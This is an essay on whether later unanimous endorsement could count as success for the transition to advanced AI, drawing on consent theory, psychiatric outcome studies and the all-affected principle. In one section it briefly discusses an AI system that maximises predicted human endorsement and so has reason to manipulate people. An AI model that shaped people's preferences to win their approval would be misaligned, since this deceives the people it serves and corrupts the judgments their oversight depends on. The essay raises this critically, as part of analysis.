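# Unanimous retrospective endorsement as a success criterion for a transition to advanced AI

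## What would it mean for everyone to endorse the AI transition afterwards?

Unanimous retrospective endorsement is a possible test of whether the transition to advanced AI has gone well. The transition is the period in which AI systems come to match and exceed people at most tasks and society reorganises around them. The transition passes if everyone it affects later judges that it was right for it to happen as it did.

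Leading AI companies describe success differently. OpenAI's mission, according to *Our principles*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's mission, according to *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition". A transition could achieve both goals and still fail the endorsement test, because people who end up richer and out of danger may still think that nobody had the right to impose it on them.

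### Six things to settle

The one-sentence version cannot yet give a verdict on anything, because it leaves six matters open.

The criterion leaves open whose judgment counts. "Every person it affects" might mean everyone alive when the transition began, or everyone alive when people are asked whether they endorse it. These groups differ because some people will have died and others will have been born in between.

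Whether everyone endorses the transition may also depend on when they are asked, since people two years into an upheaval may judge it quite differently from people fifty years past it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems reshape their users' preferences, show that AI developers already have to choose, on a small scale, which point in time counts. Drawing on work by Carroll and colleagues, they note that training a system to imitate people gives most weight to early preferences, training on human feedback gives most weight to judgments formed after the interaction, and recommender systems give most weight to whatever holds attention now.

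The criterion also needs to specify whether people are judging the outcome, the path to it, or the original decision to go ahead. A person might like the world of 2060, but deplore the decade of unemployment that led to it and think the original decision was reckless. The phrase "right for it to happen as it did" most naturally refers to the path, including where it led, and that is the default meaning here.

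To endorse the transition is to judge that it was justified, which is different from accepting it or being glad of it. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay sketching a realistic good future with superintelligent AI, includes a large group of people who are frightened of AI and "would rather none of it had happened". They largely accept it anyway because resistance is futile, much as people complain about smartphones but keep using them. The essay counts this world as a success. It may pass a test of acceptance, but it fails a test of endorsement. Someone can also be glad of a result without endorsing what caused it, as when she can afford a house only because a flood drove prices down. And she can endorse something that made her miserable, such as a quarantine.

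Endorsement also depends on what the transition is compared with, which might be a world without advanced AI, a slower transition, or the same technology controlled by other people. Finally, endorsement can be actual, found by asking people, or predicted, by forecasting what they would answer. Only a forecast is possible until the transition is over.

With these points in view the criterion fits on a line. Let P be the set of people whose judgment counts and T the set of dates at which it counts. Let E(i, t, x, b) equal 1 if person i, at date t, judges the path x justified in comparison with the alternative b, and 0 if not. Then:

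U(x, b) = 1 if and only if E(i, t, x, b) = 1 for every i in P and every t in T.

U is zero if even one person dissents on one date. E specifies the attitude being tested, so testing for acceptance requires replacing E with a different function. The predicted version replaces U with the probability, as estimated now, that U will equal 1, and requires that probability to exceed some threshold.

Whether everyone endorses a transition depends heavily on the settings, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben live through a transition in which Ana loses her trade early on and is later cured of a serious illness. Each of them scores three histories from 0 to 10 for how justified each would be, and endorses what happened if it scores higher than the alternative.

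| | What happened | No transition | A slower transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, after 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Ana, after 20 years | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben, after 2 years | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, after 20 years | 9 | 5 | 6 |

If people are asked after twenty years to compare the transition with no transition, they all endorse it. If they are asked at the same point to compare it with a slower transition, the endorsement is no longer unanimous, because Ana prefers the slower one, even though nobody's opinion of what happened has changed. If they are asked after two years, the endorsement isn't unanimous even when the alternative is no transition.

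The test can be almost trivial or almost impossible to pass, depending on the alternative people compare with what happened. Almost any survivable future passes if the alternative is human extinction. If people compare what happened with every feasible history, it has to be each person's favourite, so the test fails whenever two people have different favourites. In their single-user version, Kanwal and Tran choose a standard in between, asking whether the person would prefer a "readily available revision" of what happened. For the AI transition, a comparable alternative would be a course that the people in charge could actually have taken, though historians will argue about which courses those were.

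### A test, a rule and a claim to legitimacy

People could put the criterion to three uses, and an objection that sinks it in one may leave it standing in another.

The most modest use of this criterion is to test afterwards whether the transition succeeded. People give their verdict, which is evidence about how it went. This evidence comes too late to guide the choice of transition, though it may still guide repairs.

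Using retrospective endorsement as a rule for choosing now is much more demanding than using it to judge the transition afterwards. The chooser must forecast the judgments of people who do not yet exist or have not yet lived through the change, and has a motive to influence those judgments. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), considers a system that learns to predict human endorsement and then searches for whatever will win the most of it. The essay doubts that endorsement "interacts with maximization in the right way". This doubt seems sound, because endorsement becomes a less reliable measure when someone has a reason to manipulate it.

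Kanwal and Tran treat endorsement as a constraint rather than a quantity to maximise. In their model, an AI system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over a whole course of interaction, τ. A course is admissible only if the person's dissatisfaction with it, judged from her final preference state θ_T and written D(τ; θ_T), stays within a set tolerance. This is the closest formal model to the criterion, but in the terms used above, P has one member, T has one date, and some discontent is allowed. It also concerns a person's dealings with a system rather than a whole society's transition. Because the system partly shapes the person's final preferences, Kanwal and Tran set other limits too, including limits on manipulation.

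The most ambitious use treats later endorsement as a claim to legitimacy, meaning that the people who brought about the transition had the right to do so. Success does not establish that right. A junta may govern so well that the whole country comes to approve of the coup, but this leaves open whether the officers had the right to stage it. Legitimacy also depends on the condition people are in when they agree. *Legitimate Deliberation* gives the example of a contract signed while drunk, which may be unenforceable. Some writers give these concerns less weight. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics, partly because a number of plausible views hold that a decision-making system should be judged by the quality of its decisions, whether or not there is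 democratic input. On such views, endorsement would matter mainly as a sign that the decisions had been good.

### The neighbouring standards

Economists distinguish between judging a decision ex ante, before its outcome is known, and judging it ex post, afterwards. A sensible bet that loses was right ex ante but looks bad ex post. Retrospective endorsement is ex post by definition, but people looking back can still choose which standard to apply. They can judge the transition by how it turned out, or they can ask whether the decisions were reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Responses to a survey that didn't specify the standard would mix the two.

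A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own standards. As with the endorsement test, one person's loss can block a pass. Pareto improvement is often proposed as an aim for the transition. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* calls for coalitions of humans and AIs that can reach Pareto-improving agreements. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill credits Eric Drexler with the argument that AI-driven abundance could give everyone vastly more of what they want. But being better off is different from endorsing the transition. A man who lost his business may think the transition right because it cured other people's children, while a woman who gained from it may think it a theft. Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement also depends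 on what it is compared with. Kanwal and Tran discuss a version that approves only policies at least as good as inaction under every preference a person might come to have. Inaction always passes, and they expect that applying this standard would often mean doing nothing.

Prior consent is permission a person gives before an act that affects them, as a patient does before surgery. The patient can prevent the operation by refusing beforehand, but not by objecting afterwards. For a change on the scale of the AI transition, however, nobody can ask billions of people and wait for every answer, and those not yet born cannot be asked at all. Retrospective endorsement can include many of the people whom prior consent leaves out, but it gives them no power to prevent the change. Whether later approval can replace permission is an old question in the ethics of paternalism, where Gerald Dworkin's idea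 of future-oriented consent appeals to what a person will come to welcome.

Welfare aggregation adds everyone's gains and losses into one total. If a transition takes two units of well-being from each of a million people and gives one unit to each of five million others, the total rises by three million and the change counts as good. The standard is usable because the people who lose have no veto, and almost every large change hurts somebody. But for the same reason, a change can count as good even if hardly anyone would endorse it. Bentham's Bulldog discusses totalism, the view that a population's value depends only on its total welfare. On this view, the best world could be one with an enormous number of lives and little welfare in each. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people who remained in control and learned that they ought to create such a world probably would not do it.

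Idealised preferences are what a person would want if better informed, more reflective and free of errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. If Fred is given box A, he will look back and wish he had chosen B, which is a retrospective judgement. He would also have asked for B had he known where the diamond was, which is an idealised preference. The two agree in this case, so they are easy to confuse, but they can differ when the better-informed Fred is someone the real Fred will never become. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises the reason for idealising preferences, which is that people's current wishes may be confused, biased or self-destructive, but its own programme does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.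 The endorsement test does not need such an endpoint, because it relies on the judgements people actually come to hold, including biased ones.

### Singularity Regret and viatopia

The same 2004 paper contains the nearest thing to an origin for the criterion. In it, Yudkowsky proposed, roughly, that a superintelligent AI should be built to act on what humankind would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. One of his reasons was to keep humankind from spending eternity "desperately wishing that the programmers had done something differently". He called this danger Singularity Regret, after the singularity, a name for the upheaval that superintelligence would bring. He complained that the designers of rival proposals picked a few moral principles to build in and never asked what would happen if those principles were wrong. He saw later regret as a symptom of such a mistake and wanted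 the AI to look for it in advance: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

Unanimous retrospective endorsement requires much more than the absence of desperate regret, since a person could be indifferent to the transition without regretting it. Yudkowsky's aim was to keep humankind as a whole from endlessly regretting the programmers' choices, while the criterion requires each person to endorse the whole path. He did not seek unanimity, and in the same paper he worried that his rules for combining people's wishes might "require unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could replace them with better ones.

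No canonical text seems to defend the full criterion. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of what people hope for after artificial general intelligence, sorts the main proposals into five clusters: cooperation through abundance, liberal pluralism, waypoints that keep options open, bargains between humans and AIs, and preference extrapolation. None of them defines success as everyone's later endorsement. Preference extrapolation comes close, but it relies on a prediction of what people would endorse if they reflected well, while the full criterion requires actual people to endorse the transition afterwards.

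MacAskill's own proposal is one of the waypoints. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". In the version with notes, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The features he provisionally suggests include very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and institutions that keep many futures open and help better arguments win over time.

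Whether a society has reached viatopia depends on how good a future it is heading towards, so in principle somebody could judge this while there is still time to change course. What people think of the transition matters only indirectly. MacAskill defines an outcome as a society's whole history, so people who care about process can rate a future lower because a dictator brought it about. But a transition can still meet one standard, viatopia or unanimous endorsement, and completely fail the other. A contented population might unanimously endorse a transition that had ruled out nearly every better future, and a society well on track for a superb future might contain millions of people who never forgave how it got there.

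MacAskill uses later opinion as evidence. He argues against aiming straight at a utopia because past utopias look dystopian now, and any we design today would look abhorrent to our more enlightened descendants. He trusts their verdict because he expects them to know better, whereas the endorsement criterion counts the verdict of whoever is there to give it.

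## Can approval given later stand in for consent given beforehand?

Consent allows other people to do things that would otherwise be wrong, such as cutting someone's hair or operating on her. The widely accepted conditions, given in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025), are that the person must be informed, free of coercion and competent to decide, which is why young children cannot consent. She must also know more when the stakes are higher, so a surgeon owes a patient more explanation than a hairdresser owes a customer. In medicine, a competent patient understands the consequences of refusing as well as those of agreeing, according to *Coercion in psychiatric care* (Shah and Basu, 2010).

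Hardly anyone could meet the conditions for valid consent to the transition to advanced AI. A surgeon can tell a patient what usually happens because other people have had the operation, but no society has been through this change. Children could not validly consent even if somebody could describe it to them, and they will live with the results the longest. Adults who agree may not be choosing freely, since the change will affect them whatever they answer.

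The transition may also be impossible to undo. Sun argues that consent to what others do to one's body must always be revocable. One argument she considers is that people know too little about their future selves to give up the right to change their minds. Her example is someone who agrees to wear a particular dress, unaltered, to a gala in a year. She can know everything about the dress and still not know whether she will be pregnant by then or no longer like the style. Sun limits her conclusion to bodies and accepts that people can give away property permanently. But ignorance about one's future self is a problem for any permanent commitment, including an agreement to live in a society that nobody can change back.

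Whether later approval can stand in for prior consent matters only if the transition needs consent at all. People often change each other's lives without asking, and few would think the first carmakers needed permission from every farrier. An act needs consent when it would wrong the person without it. Developers whose products only put people out of work can reply that markets have always done this, but they can't give that reply if they take a real chance of killing people.

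### The demand for public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence is a prominent demand for agreement beforehand. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised it, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered its launch on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complaining that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is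 OK".

Public buy-in is much weaker than consent, because a public can buy in while millions of its members refuse. The statement also does not define how much support would be strong enough or how to measure it. But unlike later endorsement, public buy-in would be sought before the transition, when a lack of support could still prevent it.

That support is missing in the United States. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults the same month, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

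How many people would go further and stop development depends heavily on the question. Given four options in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 per cent of Americans chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. But 68 per cent of voters supported a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Campaigners can also read too much into such figures. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 5 per cent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of them may want regulation and also want their country to develop superintelligence first.

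Opinion elsewhere is more positive. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Positive feelings about AI are not permission to build superintelligence, since a person can like using a chatbot and still object to superintelligence.

No poll could amount to consent, because people who answer a pollster do not authorise anything. But the polls do show that many people have already objected. If these people later approve of the transition, their approval will have to override an earlier refusal, which is harder than standing in for the consent of people who had expressed no view.

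### The case for subsequent consent

Gerald Dworkin proposed future-oriented consent in a 1972 article on paternalism, the practice of overriding someone's choices for her own good. He described parents' paternalism as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. Rosemary Carter developed the idea at length in 1977, and her critics were so effective that philosophers came to consider it "dead in the water", according to Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009).

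Chwang uses an argument from parity to try to revive subsequent consent, which is approval given after an act and treated as if it had permitted the act. Everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible. If every objection to subsequent consent applies equally to prior consent, then none of them is a reason to accept only prior consent.

The most basic objection is that subsequent consent makes no sense, because nobody can permit what has already happened. Chwang replies that consenting to something requires not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated, and that people can have this attitude after the event. He had it himself when a graduate student cited one of his drafts and only then asked permission. He also argues that consent is different from gratitude, although critics often assume that subsequent consent would have to be a kind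 of gratitude. He can consent to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to eat at his own. He can also be glad of something without consenting to it. If a prankster threw his bag into a river and it turned out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, he would be glad to be rid of the scorpion but might still demand payment for the bag.

Another objection is that later consent depends on luck. If lightning kills the person before she can approve, an act that would have been permissible apparently becomes wrong. Chwang replies that moral judgments may depend either on what actually happens or on what the person acting could reasonably expect. If they depend on what actually happens, prior consent depends on luck too, since someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed. If they depend on reasonable expectations, luck makes no difference to either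 kind of consent. In an example he borrows from John Stuart Mill, an officer seizes a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him, and the officer can be confident that the man won't mind.

Critics also point out that a wrongdoer could manufacture the approval. In John Rawls's example, someone forcibly converts people to a new faith, which they then come to accept. Chwang answers that brainwashing would make prior consent equally worthless. His test is whether the person reached the approval through their own reasoning, although he admits that he cannot say exactly which causes are acceptable.

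The hardest case for Chwang is rape. A man might force himself on a woman because he has good reason to believe that she won't mind afterwards, and this is still rape. Chwang's main reply is that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time. He notes that prior consent fails here too, if the woman agreed yesterday and refuses now. Prior and later consent are alike in this respect, but Chwang has conceded that in some grave matters a present refusal defeats later consent. He doesn't say which matters these are, and a gamble with everybody's life would seem to be at least as grave.

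Chwang's definition raises a separate problem for treating unanimous retrospective endorsement as consent, because judging that the transition was justified differs from not minding it. A translator who lost her livelihood might judge that the transition was right and still insist on compensation, in which case she has endorsed it without consenting. Her neighbour might drop all his claims because he is tired of being angry, but still think the transition was indefensible. By Chwang's definition, he has consented without endorsing it. So even if Chwang is right about subsequent consent, everyone could endorse the transition without everyone having consented to it.

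### Refusal in the present

Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, argues that later approval has no bearing on whether an intervention was justified. His example is Billy, a four-year-old who would eat only ice cream if allowed. Billy's father withholds the ice cream until Billy has eaten his vegetables. Husak thinks this is justified, but not by Billy's later opinion. If it were, nobody could tell the father at dinner whether he was doing the right thing. Billy might also welcome the rule at one age and resent it at another. And the father's decision would be just as sound if Billy grew up too stubborn to appreciate it, or died before he could.

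Chwang can answer part of this, since on his view the father may need only a reasonable expectation that Billy will later approve. But the justification then rests entirely on the forecast, and Chwang accepts that, on this reading, consent strictly speaking "conveys no power at all". Relying on a forecast is fine at the bridge, because almost nobody wants to fall into a river, but it is much less safe for a change that nobody has lived through. Husak cites extensive evidence that people are bad at predicting what they will want in new circumstances. For example, young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but people who come to have the disability frequently want to go on living. This is a reason to distrust prior consent too, but an AI company would be making the prediction for strangers rather than for itself. And a forecast that is 99.9 per cent reliable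 for each of eight billion people still implies that about eight million will not approve, and the approval of the others cannot count as theirs.

Husak would ask whether the intervention was reasonable. Billy's case is easy because the interference is slight, the aim is valuable, the method is likely to work, Billy is badly placed to decide for himself, and a father is the right person to decide for him. The AI transition does badly on most of these criteria because the interference is enormous, most adults are competent to decide for themselves, and companies don't have a parent's authority to decide for them. It may not even count as paternalism, because Husak defines paternalism by its motive and the companies are also trying to make money.

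A case in *Fickle consent* (Dougherty 2013) challenges later approval more directly. Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear but loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the last moment and always regains it afterwards, and so will later say that the piercing would have been fine. Piercing his ear that morning would still be wrong. Dougherty mainly argues that present refusal outweighs past consent. He does not assume that future consent exists, but he invites anyone who believes it does to extend the principle to cover it.

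It is hard to explain why the present should have this priority. Crossing a woman's lawn against her wishes is wrong even when she isn't there to see it, so the explanation can't be that a violation is unpleasant to experience. Alfred's control over his own life isn't enough to explain it either, because the decision he made last week was also his. Dougherty argues that everyone does better under a rule that puts the current answer first, because it lets people change their minds and makes others less likely to be mistaken about whether someone has consented. The second advantage matters especially when someone is relying on future approval, since Alfred's friend can hear him say no now but has to guess what he will say next week.

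Dougherty applies the rule only to refusals made in a suitable state of mind, and he accepts that other moral considerations can outweigh it, as when someone crosses the lawn to escape a violent mob. A company might therefore argue that it may proceed over people's objections because faster progress would save so many lives. This could be a good argument, but it would justify overriding people without showing that they had agreed.

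Sun rejects subsequent consent even in cases where everything turns out well. In a real case, a woman named Jessica was about to swing into a canyon on a rope and had told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and she was glad afterwards. Sun thinks he wronged her, even though she approved both before and after the push. She also finds a serious wrong in an invented case where a surgeon repairing a broken nose adds cosmetic work that the patient has clearly refused, correctly predicting that the patient will love the result.

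Chwang could reply that both people are merely grateful, so Sun changes the story. The patient now dislikes what the surgeon did, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. This fits Chwang's definition, which would mean the surgeon did nothing wrong. Sun finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree. Chwang might claim that surgery, like sex, needs special rules. But the more cases he exempts, the closer he comes to allowing subsequent consent only where nobody refused, as in the bridge case.

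Later approval could still have some role in the AI transition. Infants and people not yet born have not refused anything, and they can only give their judgment later. Later approval therefore has a better claim to stand in for their permission than for that of adults who objected at the time.

### Permission and evidence

Later approval can serve as permission, which makes the act acceptable, or as evidence that the act did the person good. The dispute is easier to settle once these two uses are distinguished. The approval of the man with the new nose is strong evidence that the surgery benefited him, but it does not give permission for it. Husak draws the same distinction with an example about divorce. Suppose his wife leaves him and breaks his heart, and he later marries someone he loves more. He would agree that his first wife did him a favour. But if the division of their property depended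 on whether he had consented to the separation, she could not claim that he had now consented.

One strength of later approval as evidence is that it comes from people who know what the change was like. Someone asked in 2026 about life after superintelligence has to imagine it. Later approval can still mislead, because a person might have been equally glad of some other course. Dana Howard's test across alternatives addresses this possibility. Later approval also differs from hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would have agreed to under suitable conditions, because people actually give it.

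So future approval cannot give a company the right to proceed without asking. At most, the company can say that it expects people to find they have benefited, and that claim needs evidence. Some evidence of this kind comes from psychiatric patients whom hospitals admitted against their will.

### Do patients say thank you?

Many psychiatrists and other staff believe that patients they coerce will be grateful once they recover. Shah and Basu call this the "thank you" test. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) applied it to data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Researchers interviewed 1,353 of them three months after admission and asked whether the admission had been justified, on a scale from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"). This question is close to the one everyone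 would answer under the endorsement test, since it concerns whether the admission was right rather than whether the patient felt better.

Of those interviewed, 847 (62.6 per cent) gave a score above 5, which counted as approval. The remaining 506 (37.4 per cent) counted as disapproving, though some had chosen the neutral 5.

Other results vary widely. Hustoft, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, describe an English study that began with 778 involuntary patients at 22 hospitals. Of those interviewed a year later, 40 per cent felt that their admission had been justified. The two studies followed different patients under different health systems, so comparing them does not show that approval fades between three months and a year. Shah and Basu also cite a review in which between 33 and 81 per cent of patients regarded their admission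 as justified or their treatment as beneficial. Part of that range may come from combining these two judgements, since a patient can think that treatment helped him and still think that nobody had the right to impose it.

The highest figure comes from the patients who best fit Dworkin's idea. Researchers recruited 115 people who lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. Among those who regained it, 83 per cent approved in retrospect, according to Shah and Basu, even if the treatment had gone against their wishes at the time. These people resemble the child who grows up and sees the point. But they are a favourable sample, because the figure excludes patients who never regained capacity, for whom treatment had perhaps done least.

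Some of the patients who approve later never objected. Hustoft and colleagues asked 1,232 involuntary patients in Norway at admission whether they wanted to be in hospital, and 29.7 per cent said yes. If the same was true elsewhere, much of the 62.6 per cent may reflect agreement from the start. The MacArthur Coercion Study, which Shah and Basu summarise, gives a better idea of how often people change their minds. About half of the patients who at first denied that they needed to be in hospital later acknowledged that they had needed to be.

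Missing patients make all of these numbers less certain. In the ten-country study, 677 of the 2,030 patients gave no interview at three months. The approval rate for the whole group would be about 42 per cent if all of them disapproved and about 75 per cent if all of them approved. The sample was also selective from the start, because only around half of the patients at each centre were eligible and about 48 per cent of those agreed to take part. Patients who were angry with the hospital may have been the least willing to talk to researchers, which would make the published figure too high, but others may have been missing because they had recovered and moved on. Retrospective endorsement of an AI transition would have a similar gap, because anyone the transition had killed could not give an opinion.

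Even taken at face value, the 37.4 per cent who did not later approve are a serious problem for anyone who treats expected approval as permission. A doctor who committed all the patients, confident that each would later approve, would have been wrong more than a third of the time. If actual approval made an admission permissible, hospitals would have wronged only the patients who did not approve, even where they had treated the others in the same way for the same reasons.

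Disapproval does not prove that an admission was a mistake, though. Some patients were still ill when they gave their opinion, and 152 were still in hospital. Admission may also have saved the life of someone who will always resent it.

The patients' disapproval does show how far a coercive intervention can fall short of unanimity even under fairly favourable conditions. The law regulates psychiatric admission, staff are supposed to act for the patient's benefit, and many patients cannot decide for themselves. None of these conditions holds for most of the people the AI transition will affect.

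Later approval also depended on how the hospital had behaved. Among patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7 per cent thought their admission justified, compared with 64.6 per cent of the rest, and the association persisted after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for symptom severity. In the MacArthur study, both voluntary and involuntary patients felt less coerced if they believed others had acted out of genuine concern and had let them tell their side of the story. AI developers who hope for approval later therefore have a practical reason to consult people now, even if they cannot obtain everyone's consent.

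## Whose endorsement counts?

Anyone who consults people about the transition, or later asks for their endorsement, must decide which people to ask. Political philosophers have mostly approached this problem through the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no vote on what he does. A company building superintelligence in California would similarly affect people in other countries who have no vote on what it does.

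A rival principle gives a say only to people bound by a law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in its best version and suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle. It would be little use here anyway, because a company's decision that puts translators out of work is not a law, so the principle would give them no say in it.

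### A group that depends on the decision

*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) points out that nobody can list the people a decision affects until the decision has been made. Suppose a country votes on whether to build superintelligence. A yes vote would change the lives of everyone abroad, while a no vote would leave their lives much as before and so, on a narrow reading, would not affect them. If the people affected are the ones entitled to vote, nobody knows who they are until the result is in, but the result depends on who votes.

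Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom the decision might affect. As Fung and Gray describe it, everyone in the world would have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could affect them. In a later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin explains why this seems strange to people who are used to national elections. Neighbours once had more frequent, certain, deep and wide-ranging dealings with each other than with anybody else, so it made sense for them to govern themselves together. Proximity mattered only as a proxy for those dealings, and it has become a poor one.

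Hindsight solves part of Goodin's problem, because by 2060, say, researchers can try to find out whom the decision affected. But the transition will also have changed who can be asked, far more than an ordinary election changes its own electorate. It may have killed some people and saved others, it will have altered who was born, and it may have created AI systems with interests of their own.

The most straightforward judges are people who live through the whole transition, including today's children. They would have existed with or without it, most of them remember what came before, and they can say what they think. Nobody would seriously leave them out, but after a century hardly any of them will be left.

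### The dead

About 60 million people die each year. If the transition took twenty years, more than a billion of the people alive at its start would therefore die before it ended, even if AI harmed none of them.

If only survivors' endorsement counts, the criterion can become easier to meet when more people die. Suppose a war over AI kills one billion of eight billion people, and the other seven billion go on to live so well that they all endorse what happened, so the transition meets the criterion. If the war had killed half as many people, and a few of the extra survivors had stayed too bitter to do so, the transition would have failed.

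Worse, human extinction passes the test if P contains only people alive on the date of the survey. In the formula given earlier, U equals 1 if every member of P endorses the transition, and if nobody is alive, P has no members who could withhold endorsement. Requiring P to have at least one member would hardly help, since one contented survivor would then be enough.

If the dead count as dissenters, no transition could pass, because about two people die every second. A narrower rule would count only people the transition killed, but any technology on this scale will kill somebody, as cars and electricity have. It would also be hard to decide which deaths to count. A man who kills himself two years after losing his job to an AI system might count, and so might a patient who dies because of a hospital AI system's mistake, even if the same system saved a hundred others.

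Philosophers disagree about whether the dead should be included. Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, argues that the all-affected principle implies they should be, because events can still harm them or affect them legally. Most people would probably resist this. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people deny that anything happening after someone's death can harm or benefit them. The dispute matters less here because people killed by the transition, such as a woman who dies in 2031 from an engineered virus, were alive when it affected them. Posthumous harm matters only for people who die of something else, such as a poet who dies of a stroke that same year and whose readers all later switch to machine-written verse.

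One compromise is to use each person's last recorded judgment. A man dying of cancer in 2035 might tell an interviewer that the transition was right even though the cure will come too late for him, and there is no good reason to ignore him. But people who die early in the transition have little of it to look back on, and people who die suddenly may leave no judgment. Asking their relatives to guess would replace actual endorsement with hypothetical endorsement.

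In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö discusses a similar difficulty with people not yet born. He warns that including only some of those affected "may create a bias in their favour", and suggests that it might be better to include nobody. Counting only survivors creates an obvious bias, since they are likely to be the people the transition treated best. But including nobody would leave no test, so it seems better to keep the survivors' verdict and report the deaths beside it. Few people would call a transition a success if they read that all seven billion survivors endorsed it and that one billion people were killed.

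### People who owe their existence to the transition

People born later are also unusual judges, because most of them would not have existed if the transition had gone differently. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point famous as the non-identity problem. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child. In a passage that Tännsjö quotes, Parfit imagines a choice between two economic policies, one of which slightly raises the standard of living for a century. The choice gradually changes who marries whom and when they have children. After three centuries, Parfit thinks, there might be nobody in the community who would have been born whichever policy was chosen.

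The AI transition would probably work faster than that, because it could change where people live and how they spend their days within a few years. A girl born in 2045 might have parents who met on a retraining course after losing their jobs. Without the transition she would never have been born, so she would have had neither a better life nor a worse one.

Tännsjö argues that major political decisions do not affect people in the distant future, at least in the ordinary sense of "affect". If we had decided differently, those people would not have been better or worse off, because other people would have lived instead. If the endorsement test counted only people affected in this sense, it would exclude most people born after the transition.

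For this purpose, "affected" needs to include anyone whose life the transition substantially shapes, whether or not another life was available to them. One of Tännsjö's own examples shows why. He imagines a decision that leads to the existence of many people so miserable that their lives are not worth living, and he expects them to protest, "why did you do this to us?" If the test left these people out because they could not have had better lives, it would miss the worst thing the transition did.

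People born after the transition may judge it leniently if their endorsement counts. Tännsjö considers people whose quality of life is low because their ancestors disposed of nuclear waste badly. He argues that as long as their lives are worth living, they must be happy about what their ancestors did, because otherwise they would never have been born. By the same reasoning, later generations could be grateful for a transition that left them all with poor lives that were still worth living.

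But people can be glad to exist without endorsing what led to their existence. Many Europeans are alive because the Second World War brought their grandparents together, and very few think the war was justified. Elizabeth Harman's case of a teenage mother who loves her child raises a similar question about parents. Tännsjö himself believes that disposing of the waste badly would be wrong even though it would wrong nobody in particular, and the people living with the waste could agree with him.

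Still, approval from people born later is weaker evidence than approval from people who would have existed anyway, because people born later have some reason to be glad of nearly any path that gave them decent lives. For the same reason, their disapproval is stronger evidence. Their share of the answers also grows the later the survey is held. In 2126 almost everyone who responded would owe their existence to the transition, so a favourable verdict would be easier to get and would be weaker evidence of success.

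The transition will prevent some people from ever being born, and they cannot object. Tännsjö compares a future with no people, one with a few extremely happy people and one with many moderately happy people. Nobody in any of these futures would be inclined to protest, at least on their own behalf, so an endorsement test gives no reason to prefer one to another. Anyone who thinks extinction would be bad partly because of the good lives it would prevent needs a different standard, such as welfare aggregation.

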